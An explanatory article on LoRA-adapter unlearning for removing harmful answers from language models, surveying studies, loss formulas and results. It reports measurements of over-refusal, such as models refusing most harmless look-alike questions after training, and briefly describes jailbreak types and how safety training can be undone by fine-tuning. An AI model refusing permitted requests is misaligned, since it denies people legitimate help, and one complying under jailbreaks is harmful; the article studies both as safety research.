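# Removing harmful behaviour from language models with small adapters, and the over-refusal it can cause

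## What adapter-based unlearning is and what it is meant to achieve

Adapter-based unlearning changes a trained language model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of output, usually harmful answers. Developers train a small set of added weights, called the adapter, and leave the model's original weights unchanged. Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, some of it dangerous, and retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive to do each time someone finds another thing it should not explain.

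Llama-2-chat-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion weights, normally refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but it often complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its safety training. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of jailbreak and found that the model answered between 20% and 67% of a standard list of harmful requests, depending on the jailbreak. They then trained it to make bomb-making answers less likely. The model stopped giving the dangerous answer, but it also lost a harmless one about potassium nitrate, which is used in explosives, fertiliser and preserved food. When asked what the compound is for, the original model had listed nine uses, while the retrained model mentioned "medical and industrial applications" and warned against taking it without medical supervision.

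*Unlearning* means training a finished model so that it no longer shows a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The *forget set* holds examples of what the model should stop producing, here harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The *retain set* holds examples of behaviour that should stay the same. A *boundary set* holds harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones in topic or wording, such as the potassium nitrate question. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests. It is one kind of *collateral damage*, which is any unwanted change outside the forget set, including lost capability and weakened refusals. The retrained Llama did not refuse the potassium nitrate question, so counting refusals would not have detected the loss. The *harmful compliance rate*, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful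 requests that the model answers.

An early survey put the aim into two conditions. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, write F(D; θ) for the outputs of a model with weights θ on a dataset D, and d for a distance between two sets of outputs. The new weights θ′ should then make

d(F(D_f; θ), F(D_f; θ′)) as large as possible, and

d(F(D_r; θ), F(D_r; θ′)) as small as possible,

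where D_f is the forget set and D_r the retain set. Both conditions are looser than they look. Gibberish lies far from the original harmful answer, and so does a polite refusal, and so does a different harmful answer. The second condition, for its part, protects the question about fertiliser only if somebody thought to put questions of that sort into the retain set.

### Data, knowledge and behaviour

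Researchers use the word "unlearning" for at least three targets, the oldest of which is training data. For example, a person withdraws consent for the use of their records, and the developer must supply a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on them. A model retrained without the records provides a clear standard for success, but retraining a large language model is too expensive to make the comparison.

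Knowledge is a vaguer target because it rarely comes from documents that anyone can identify. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a LessWrong post, distinguishes facts (the steps for making a weapon) from skills (writing certain kinds of code) and tendencies (being manipulative). A commenter, aog, observed that a model might learn to help with a biological weapon from textbooks that are each innocuous. Removing the influence of particular documents would not help much in that case.

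The third target is behaviour, meaning what the model does when someone asks. A model can encode the chemistry of explosives and never state it, and a tendency such as dishonesty may rest on no particular fact. Most work on harmful requests trains on behaviour and measures behaviour, even when it is described as removing knowledge. Lu and colleagues describe their method as removing harmful knowledge, but one of their controls shows that a low compliance rate alone proves little. They replaced the harmful answers in the forget set with strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and trained the model away from those. Compliance under one jailbreak still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks dropped by about two points, and their explanation is that the model had become worse at following instructions of every kind. When they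 added training terms to protect general ability, compliance rose back to 19.0%. With real harmful answers and the same protection, it stayed at 0.6%, so the content of the forget set did matter. This doesn't establish that the knowledge was gone, since removed knowledge can sometimes return after further training.

Knowledge is hard to verify, but scasper's post argues for targeting it because a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. By 2023, safety training had proved easy to undo with jailbreaks or small amounts of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Developers cannot foresee every trigger for a failure before release, but a model that lacks the capability behind a failure should not fail in that way under any trigger. The post distinguishes *passive* scoping, which leaves the model incapable of anything except its task,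 from *active* scoping, which removes a specified list of things. Unlearning with a forget set is active scoping, so it can protect against unforeseen triggers for a listed harm, but much less against a harm that nobody listed.

Even removing what is on the list has drawn objections. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted models to lose the inclination to deceive but keep the ability to notice deception in others, and both draw on much of the same understanding. scasper also expected unlearning by fine-tuning to work poorly, citing evidence that fine-tuning adds something like a thin wrapper around mechanisms the model already has. Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning, so this doubt applies to adapters too.

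### How the adapter works

The adapter in question is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of internal activations x. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer picks, and α is a constant that scales the update. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that A usually starts with random values and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapter has no effect on the model at first, and training changes only A and B.

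For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full training would adjust 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, the adapter's matrices A and B have 8 × 4096 numbers each, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the full matrix. Over a whole model, the share of numbers trained depends on the rank and on how many matrices get an adapter. The share is typically between 0.1% and 1% in *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method that uses LoRA to remove facts from 7-billion-weight models.

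Adapters are attractive partly because they reduce the memory and computation needed for training. Ordinary training with the common Adam optimiser stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it adjusts, so a model with 7 billion weights needs room for about 28 billion numbers, not counting activations. Training an adapter with 1% as many weights reduces that to roughly 7.3 billion. The arithmetic in each training step falls far less, because the computation must still run forwards and backwards through all the frozen layers. LUNE's claimed tenfold saving in computation therefore also depends on using a small dataset and making few passes over it.

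Adapters are also convenient. Each change is one small file that a developer can load, swap for another or remove, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Merging the adapter's update BA into the weights W avoids any slowdown in use. Reversibility has a drawback for a safety measure, though, because if a developer publishes the adapter as a separate file alongside open weights, anyone can decline to load it.

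It is tempting to conclude that a change of 0.39% must also be a gentle one. Yang and colleagues list knowledge retention among LoRA's advantages, on the ground that the pretrained weights stay intact. They do, but the model computes with W′, and BA is generally a full matrix, so every one of the 16.8 million entries of W′ can differ from its counterpart in W. The case of rank 1 makes the point clearest. There B is a single column b and A a single row a, and the layer's output becomes

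W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

If an activation x has a component along a, the adapter pushes it in the direction b, whether the request behind x concerned explosives or fertiliser. A low rank limits the number of directions in which the adapter can push, but not how strongly it pushes or how many requests it affects.

### Origins

Unlearning as a way to stop large language models from giving harmful answers goes back to *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), by Yao, Xu and Liu at ByteDance. The paper presented it as a less resource-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of aligning a model with human preferences. Unlearning needs only examples of bad answers, which developers can collect from user reports or from their own attempts to provoke the model, whereas RLHF needs good answers, which people often have to write. The paper set four goals: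 the model should stop giving the harmful answers in the forget set, it should also stop giving harmful answers to similar prompts it had not seen, its answers to normal prompts should stay close to the original model's, and the process should take few resources.

Yao and colleagues mainly used gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make harmful answers less probable. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it took about 2% of the computing time of RLHF and left a harmful compliance rate of 1%, against 4% for RLHF. On Llama 2 7B, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. The models instead produced mostly blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues defended this by arguing that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful outputs, because one bad answer can lose more trust than hundreds of good ones gain. That may be a reasonable priority, but few people would want to use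 the resulting models as chat assistants.

In the same experiments, Yao and colleagues used LoRA only for Llama 2 and trained all the weights of the OPT models. They scored how closely each model's answers to normal questions resembled those of the original model, with higher scores meaning a closer match. With the version of their method that also trains on random replies, the score fell from −0.778 to −0.943 for the fully trained OPT-1.3B, and from −0.421 to −1.319 for Llama 2 with its adapter. These results don't fairly compare the two ways of training, since the models differ and the adapter's learning rate was a hundred times higher. An automatic rating of answer quality also barely changed for Llama 2. Still, Llama 2's ordinary answers changed even though the adapter trained less than roughly 1% of the weights.

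Adapter-like methods were appearing elsewhere at about this time. Si and colleagues describe one that inserts a trainable "unlearning layer" into each block of a frozen model, and another that trains a LoRA module on unwanted behaviour and then subtracts it. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) also uses subtraction, in a method called SKU. SKU trains a copy of the model to give harmful answers, to give harmful answers that don't match the question, and to drift away from the original's responses to normal prompts. It then takes the difference between the copy and the original and subtracts it from the original, which reverses the effects of all three kinds of training. On Llama 2 7B, the harmful compliance rate fell from 57% to 3%. Perplexity, a measure of how disfluent a text is, rose from 19.8 to 24.9 on normal prompts, compared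 with over 1,000 for gradient ascent. The tests covered only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

Eraser followed two months later and targeted jailbreaks, using LoRA on a model that already had safety training. To address the potassium nitrate problem, Lu and colleagues had another model pick out the things named in the harmful answers, generated harmless questions about each, and trained the adapter to answer those questions as the original model would. In effect, they used a boundary set during training. Compliance under the four jailbreaks fell to between 0.6% and 8.8%, while average benchmark accuracy stayed at about 64%.

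### Refusal training and filters

Unlearning is an alternative to more familiar defences such as refusal training, which shows the model harmful requests and raises the probability that it refuses them. Refusal training makes the harmful answer less likely only as a by-product, and perhaps only for requests that resemble the ones in training. Unlearning lowers the probability of the harmful answer directly. In practice the two approaches overlap. Eraser, an unlearning method, also trains the model to preserve its existing refusals, and compliance under one jailbreak was 2.9% without that training term and 0.6% with it.

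Lu and colleagues compared the approaches on Llama-2-chat-7B. They trained one version to refuse prompts that had already made the original model give harmful answers, and it performed about as well as Eraser against attacks of those types. On a fourth type, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals and was not used to train either model, the refusal-trained version complied 13.7% of the time and Eraser 8.8%. The gap was larger on 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, such as the legal risks of a crime or how to talk someone out of it. The original model refused 8% of these, Eraser refused one question more, and the refusal-trained model refused 49%. But Yao and colleagues' unlearning method, applied to the same model, led it to refuse 46%. So lowering the probability of harmful answers does not prevent over-refusal, and Eraser probably did better because it was also trained on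 harmless questions. This conclusion is tentative because the test covered only one model and three question templates.

A filter acts on a model's input or output and leaves the weights alone. The one in this comparison repeatedly deletes pieces of the request to break up the jailbreak, so that the model itself refuses. It raised the average response time from 6.7 to 11.5 seconds and refused 8 of 100 ordinary instructions, while Eraser refused none. It beat Eraser on one attack, which appends a short string of nonsense to the request, but it was tested only on strings tuned against the unprotected model, which are easier to stop. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A change merged into the weights is part of the download. However, it covers only the harms in the forget set, and Lu and colleagues concede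 that listing every harm is hard.

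## Choosing what to remove and assembling the examples

Before training an adapter, a developer has to decide whether to target knowledge or behaviour. The decision affects which examples to collect, and there is some evidence that it also affects which training loss will work.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared a knowledge target with a behaviour target in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The knowledge target was dangerous information about biology and computer security, which they measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice test. The behaviour target was toxicity, or writing abusive text, which they measured by giving the models prompts that tend to provoke it and scoring the continuations with a classifier.

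To remove knowledge, they started from RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model until its activations on forget-set text point in a random direction. Their version compares only the angles between activations and adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training. The same loss, applied to toxic text, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

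Atil and colleagues explain the gap by how models represent toxicity. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that separate toxic from harmless text using the activations at one layer. Each probe yields a direction along which toxic and harmless text differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A loss that acts on a single direction would therefore miss most of the toxicity signal elsewhere in the network. Their toxicity loss covers nine layers:

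L_forget = Σᵢ (hᵢ · vᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the activation at layer i for the last token of a toxic text, and vᵢ is the probe's direction at that layer. The loss reaches zero when the activations have no component along any of these directions. In trials on Llama, targeting one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while targeting larger groups usually reduced it more.

Atil and colleagues cite earlier work that traces factual recall to particular words in a sentence and particular depths in the network, but they did not repeat those measurements. They report no test of the toxicity loss on dangerous knowledge and mention no adapter. Their knowledge method failed on Llama, where the combined score for forgetting and general ability fell from 0.29 to 0.00; their formula gives zero when general ability has dropped to the level of guessing. The paper therefore doesn't settle which loss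 suits which target, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that a loss with good WMDP results will also remove a behaviour. The choice of loss also affects which examples they need to collect, because RMU needs only text about the dangerous subject, whereas a probe needs examples with and without the behaviour.

Helping with harmful requests involves both knowledge and behaviour. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups secrets, behaviours and capabilities as safety targets. The typical failure it describes is that training suppresses a skill but someone can recover it. The survey recommends checking safety targets for robustness, efficacy and utility. It recommends checking specificity, which is whether anything besides the target changed, for copyright but not for safety. This omission is surprising because safety training often harms a model's answers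 to innocent questions.

### The forget set is finite and the retain set is not

Developers can list the facts about an event or the harmful tasks in a policy and check that the list is complete, but they cannot do this for the retain set, which stands for everything else the model knows or does. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this an asymmetric generalisation problem. Forgetting has to extend to every way of asking about a few facts, while retention has to extend to a huge number of facts that no example mentions. The harmless examples in the retain set therefore help define the target by showing the model where forgetting should stop.

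One of their forget topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They split it into 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each. A direct question names the event and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event, and an indirect question identifies the event only through clues such as its date. For the retain set, they wrote questions at 16 distances from the topic, from the shuttle's earlier flights to unrelated accidents. They also added questions with the same form (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres), questions with the same words (the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench) and general knowledge questions.

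To test whether all this was necessary, they first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a simpler dataset, with only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions about related topics. They then asked each model, "In the word Challenger, what is the first letter to make a second appearance?" The correct answer is L. The table gives each model's answer, its accuracy on harmless questions that share words with the forget set, and the share of the 25 facts that at least one question still elicited.

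| Method | Answer to the letter question | Accuracy on questions with shared words | Facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | L | 70% | 100% |
| GradDiff | S, then false claims about matching letters | 42% | 16% |
| JensUn | No double L in the word | 64% | 12% |
| NPO | C | 58% | 96% |
| PDU | E, which appears twice | 64% | 92% |
| RMU | "Answer" repeated many times | 56% | 100% |
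| JensUn++ | L | 70% | 4% |

GradDiff, NPO and PDU lower the probability of the original answers, while JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse. PDU came close, since "Challenger" does have two Es, but the second L comes before the second E. RMU's failure is the most revealing, because the model broke down at every capitalised "Challenger" but not at the word in lower case. It had linked forgetting to a string of letters more than to a shuttle. In the simpler dataset, "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, so no example showed the model that the word could be harmless.

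Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on their full dataset. GradDiff's accuracy across all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% for the original model. The share of recoverable facts fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 92% to 36% for PDU. They conclude that the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of method. Their results mostly support this, although NPO's retain accuracy fell by a percentage point and RMU still left every fact recoverable. JensUn++ is their own method and they tuned it on the Challenger topic, which may inflate its results. When they removed four topics in turn from three models, it still lost 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions closest to those topics. These results all concern facts, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

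### Forgetting what the model never knew

A short forget list can miss things the model knows, but lengthening it may add things the model never knew. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call any mismatch between the list and the model's knowledge "forget-set misalignment". They studied it with TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, because they could control which facts the model learned.

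The experiment used 15 facts for each of 20 authors: five that the model had memorised and a deletion request covered, five that it had memorised but the request left out, and five that it had never seen. Two runs of gradient ascent took 60 steps each. One used only the memorised facts in the request, and the other also used the unseen facts. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the correct answers.

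| Facts tested | Before | After forgetting known facts | After forgetting known and unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised and in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorised but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unseen facts hardly improved forgetting but made the model much less confident about other authors. Harder training alone does not explain this. After 48 steps, the two runs had similar probabilities on the requested facts (0.327 and 0.350), but the probability on the retain set was 0.669 without the unseen facts and 0.435 with them. The model's answers differed less than its probabilities. At the end of training, the overlap between its wording on the retain set and the correct answers was 0.640 in one run and 0.609 in the other.

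The reason lies in the gradients. If g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on any other dataset D by approximately

ΔL(D) ≈ η (g_F · g_D)

Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for memorised facts overlapped little with that of the retain set, while the gradient for unseen facts overlapped much more. The model has no specific memory of the unseen facts, so the update disturbs weights that the model uses for many other answers. This fits the general decline that Lu and colleagues saw when they trained a model away from random strings.

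The second row of the table shows the opposite error. When the request left out half of the facts the model had memorised about an author, the probability of the omitted facts fell only about as much as that of facts about other people. Forgetting therefore did not spread to the omitted facts about the same author.

Kim and colleagues propose questioning the model first and building the forget set from claims that appear consistently in its answers. A developer who wants to remove a harmful behaviour could similarly run the harmful requests through the model and build the set from its actual answers. It is unclear whether this would avoid the same damage, because their experiment covered only personal facts and one rather crude training method.

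### Listing what to keep

Exclusive Unlearning does away with the forget list. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what the model should keep, such as answering medical questions, and train it to forget the rest. For the forget set they use text that the model generates itself, on the reasoning that its outputs reflect what it knows. The loss is

L(θ) = λ E_{x∼p_θ}[log p_θ(x)] + (1 − λ) E_{x∼D_r}[−log p_θ(x)]

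where p_θ is the model's own distribution over texts, D_r is the retain set and λ sets the balance. The first term makes whatever the model would write less probable, which pushes it toward treating every next token as equally likely. The second is ordinary training on the retain set. Since a model in this state produces noise outside its domain, Sasaki and colleagues add a check that returns a fixed refusal whenever the output distribution is close to uniform.

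Tests of Exclusive Unlearning used small Llama and OLMo models, with medical instructions as the retain set. On two sets of jailbreaks, it reduced Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's harmful compliance rates from 52.5% and 51.1% to 0.0% and 0.3%. Unlearning with 40,000 listed harmful examples left them at 21.0% and 22.9%. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Exclusive Unlearning reduced the rates from 29.2% and 26.6% to 0.3% and 0.2%, while unlearning with listed examples left them above 40%. Part of that failure comes from the medical data, because training on it alone raised compliance to about 46%.

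The model loses almost all its other abilities. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes abilities whether or not they are harmful, and that it is less suited to general-purpose models. A general assistant that refused all questions outside medicine would be over-refusing on a huge scale. The model may also lose some medical ability. OLMo's average on four medical multiple-choice tests fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, although its score for summarising medical questions rose. A hospital might accept these losses in a single-purpose tool, but the method has no obvious way to separate a question about safe doses of a drug from one about poisoning somebody with it, because both belong to the subject that the model is supposed to keep.

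### Drawing a line within one subject

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, address this problem for politics. They work at Multiverse Computing and are describing the company's own method. They want a model to refuse political manipulation and still answer factual questions about the same people and events. They train their adapter to refuse, which is not unlearning in the strict sense, but the developer has to label the examples in much the same way.

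They wrote pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. In another, the harmless request asks about the constitutional effects of a military coup in Pakistan, and the harmful one asks for a compelling argument for permanently disbanding the army. Requests for facts, history or explanation count as harmless, and requests for persuasion, propaganda, incitement or demeaning content count as harmful. A request for a subjective discussion is not enough to justify refusal.

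Many people would dispute these labels, since newspapers often publish arguments like the two "harmful" ones. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is a choice made for a particular product, not an objective truth. Generated pairs also need checking for simpler mistakes. For example, the harmless question about Pakistan dates the coup to 2019, when there was none, so a good answer would have to correct the question.

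The harmless half of each pair is needed to limit over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B using only harmful political requests. Refusals of such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. However, the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, up from 2% before training. Refusal therefore spread far beyond politics, whereas Kim and colleagues found that forgetting hardly spread from one fact about an author to another. In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts cut refusals of the harmless half of unseen pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful half fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The ConceptGuard method also uses matched pairs.

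The adapter learned from refusals that the model itself had written. On the first attempt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 requests. Discarding those requests would probably have removed the ones the model was most inclined to answer. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the failures to 79, though the paper doesn't claim that this improved the final model.

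Second, the source of the harmless answers affected over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers with Qwen's own, after checking that these were not refusals, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe answers increased modestly. The smaller drop, 10 percentage points, is not much larger than the differences of up to 8 points they found on XSTest between runs with different random seeds. The same classifier filtered the training data and scored the refusals, so its mistakes could affect both.

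### A worked specification

Suppose that a developer wants a general chat assistant to stop writing messages that trick people out of money. The target should be the behaviour, because the model needs to know how scams work in order to warn people about them. The first five pairs might look like this:

| Forget set | Boundary set |
|---|---|
| An email that poses as the reader's bank and asks for a password | A notice from a bank about how to recognise such emails |
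| A phone script for a caller who pretends to be a grandchild in trouble | A message from a real grandchild asking for help with the rent |
| An invoice that imitates a known supplier but gives a fraudster's account | A polite reminder about a genuine unpaid invoice |
| A plan for winning a stranger's affection online and then asking for money | Advice for someone who suspects an online partner of doing this |
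| An advert for an investment that the user admits does not exist | An account of how a famous pyramid scheme gained people's trust |

The first, fourth and fifth counterparts protect knowledge about fraud, and the other two protect the ordinary skill of asking for money. The developer runs the forget requests through the model, with jailbreaks where necessary, and pairs each one with a harmful answer the model gave. Each request also needs many rewordings, including some that describe the deception without calling it deception. Five pairs are only a start; Peleg and colleagues used about 750 training questions for the Challenger disaster alone.

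The rest of the retain set should include examples that resemble the harmful requests in topic, format or wording. The topics could range from banking and online security, through consumer law, to more distant subjects. The set also needs emails and phone scripts unrelated to money, and harmless questions that use words such as "pyramid" or "phishing". It should cover general knowledge and everyday instructions, and include refusals of other harmful requests so that the adapter doesn't weaken those refusals. The original model can supply the answers if someone checks them. The developer should reserve some rewordings, some pairs and a few entire subjects only for testing.

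Some requests will still be hard to place. A company's security team might ask for a fake bank email to test its staff, and that email could be identical to the one in the first row. The developer has to put the request in one column or the other, or leave it out and accept whatever the model does with it.

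## Suppression objectives: lowering the probability of harmful output

After pairing requests with harmful answers, a developer chooses the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A suppression objective is a loss that falls as the harmful answers become less likely. The main versions differ in how strongly they keep lowering an answer's probability once it is already low.

### Gradient ascent

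Ordinary training reduces the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent increases it on the forget set. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

L_GA(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D_f}[log p_θ(y|x)]

where x is a request, y is a harmful answer and p_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. The loss rewards any reduction in this probability, however small it already is. Because cross-entropy has no upper bound, the reward has no limit. Cutting a probability from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹, although no user would notice the second change.

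The updates in gradient ascent don't shrink as harmful output becomes less likely. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. In ordinary training p approaches 1, so the derivative and the updates approach zero. In gradient ascent p approaches 0, and the derivative rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the updates are strongest against answers the model has already stopped giving.

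Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They showed that in a simple linear classifier each step of gradient ascent moves the weights by a roughly constant amount, so the weights keep drifting for as long as training lasts. They then used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. General performance soon fell to zero. The model briefly became more like one retrained without those authors, then less like it, and its answers turned into gibberish. A model that had never encountered the authors would be unsure of the facts about them but would not treat the correct answers as almost impossible.

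*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case in which OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of about 10⁷¹ after gradient ascent on a Harry Potter benchmark. Guessing uniformly at random among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000, so the model assigned the evaluation text a far lower probability than random guessing would.

### Gradient difference and growing weights

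Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D_r}[−log p_θ(y|x)] + λ E_{(x,y)∼D_f}[log p_θ(y|x)]

The loss in Peleg and colleagues' GradDiff falls as a model's retained answers become more likely and its harmful answers less likely, with λ setting the balance. The two terms are badly matched, because the retain term can't fall below zero while the forget term has no lower limit. With λ = 1, reducing a harmful answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss by 23. If the same update made a typical retained answer a million times less likely, that would add only 13.8, so the total loss would still fall.

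Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, analysed what this does to the weights. Their argument starts from another way of writing the cross-entropy of a token y:

−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

Here z_j is the logit of token j. The right-hand side can grow without limit only if some gap z_j − z_y does, so the logits must also grow without limit. The final layer computes the logits by multiplying its input activations by a weight matrix. If those activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations are unbounded, the gradient grows without limit instead, because it is proportional to their size and the other factor does not vanish under gradient ascent. Under further assumptions, the growth spreads to earlier layers.

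The proof covers pure gradient ascent in a plain feedforward network with trainable weights, so it doesn't carry over directly to an adapter on a frozen language model. Garg and colleagues took measurements in a setting closer to that case, training rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, with gradient difference for 1,000 steps. The size of the gradient reached about 100,000. The growth was much larger in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

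Their fix applies a bounded function φ to every entry of the adapter's update in the feedforward layers:

W′ = W + φ(BA)

Two functions have been tried, tanh and a sine, sin(100·BA), and both keep every entry of the adapter's weight update between −1 and 1. With the sine, gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. Limiting the update doesn't change the loss function, so training can still reduce the loss by making a negligible probability even smaller. Each forward pass also takes more computation. An ordinary adapter can multiply the input by A and then by B, but the sine needs the full matrix BA, which has about 45 million entries in a large layer of a 7-billion-weight model.

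The table gives results for removing 10% of the TOFU authors from Phi-1.5. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one retrained without those authors, so values near zero mean the two are easy to tell apart. Utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 |
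| Gradient difference, ordinary adapter | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 |
| Gradient difference, tanh adapter | 0.342 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference, sine adapter | 0.943 | 0.52 |
| ME+GD, ordinary adapter | 0.786 | 0.52 |

The bounded adapters clearly beat the ordinary one under the same loss, but the headline figure of 0.943 is probably too high, since five repeated runs averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.021. ME+GD weakens the claim that adapters need bounded weights, because it did about as well as the bounded adapters using an ordinary adapter and a different forgetting loss, which pushes the model's predictions toward uniform.

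Other results are less favourable. For Llama 3.1 70B, Garg and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.85 to 0.92 in their text but 0.42 to 0.48 in their table. When they removed news articles from Llama 2 7B, the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell by about a quarter, from 55.2 to 42.1. All these tests concern facts and documents, and none measures responses to harmful requests.

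### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss so that the push weakens as forgetting proceeds. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected answers:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) E_{(x,y)∼D_f}[log(1 + (p_θ(y|x) / p_0(y|x))^β)]

Here p_0 is the original model and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as a harmful answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model, but it can't go below zero, so the room for further decrease shrinks.

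Differentiating the loss shows how the damping works. Write q for the ratio p_θ/p_0 raised to the power β. The gradient of NPO is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by

2q / (q + 1)

At the start, the two models are identical, so q = 1 and the weight is 1. The table shows how the weight falls for two values of β. The second column converts the ratio for a whole answer into an average change per token, assuming a 100-token answer.

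| Ratio of new to original probability | Average ratio per token | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00002 |

Plain ascent would have a weight of 1 in every row, and NPO approaches plain ascent as β approaches zero. In a 100-token answer, a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ means that each token has kept 79% of its original probability on average. NPO's weight on a long answer can therefore fall most of the way to zero while the model is still fairly likely to write something close to that answer.

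Experiments have found this weakness in NPO. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) tracked NPO's damping weight while Llama-2-7B was forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors. The weight dropped quickly, and then the loss and the measure of extractable text barely changed. The damping worked like early stopping and could leave the forgetting incomplete. Gradient ascent went too far instead, with its loss still falling long after the extraction score had reached zero. A gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO produces weaker forgetting than gradient ascent but does less harm to the rest of the model.

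Damping slows collapse but does not always prevent it. In the baselines Garg and colleagues list for the news articles, NPO alone reduced both the unwanted and the retained knowledge to zero. With a retain loss added, the model almost stopped reciting the articles word for word (its score fell from 58.4 to 1.2), but its score on questions about them fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. The retained knowledge fell further, from 55.2 to 40.5. For a dangerous procedure, the ability to answer questions probably matters more than the ability to recite the exact wording.

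An adapter makes NPO cheaper to run. The loss needs the original model's probabilities, which normally means computing them in advance or keeping a second copy in memory. With an adapter, the developer can switch it off and use the frozen weights underneath. Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used this to add a third term to the loss:

L = L_NPO + γ L_r + δ K_r

L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. K_r is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved on the same examples. Computing K_r requires the original model's probability for every possible token, and these would take too much space to store in advance.

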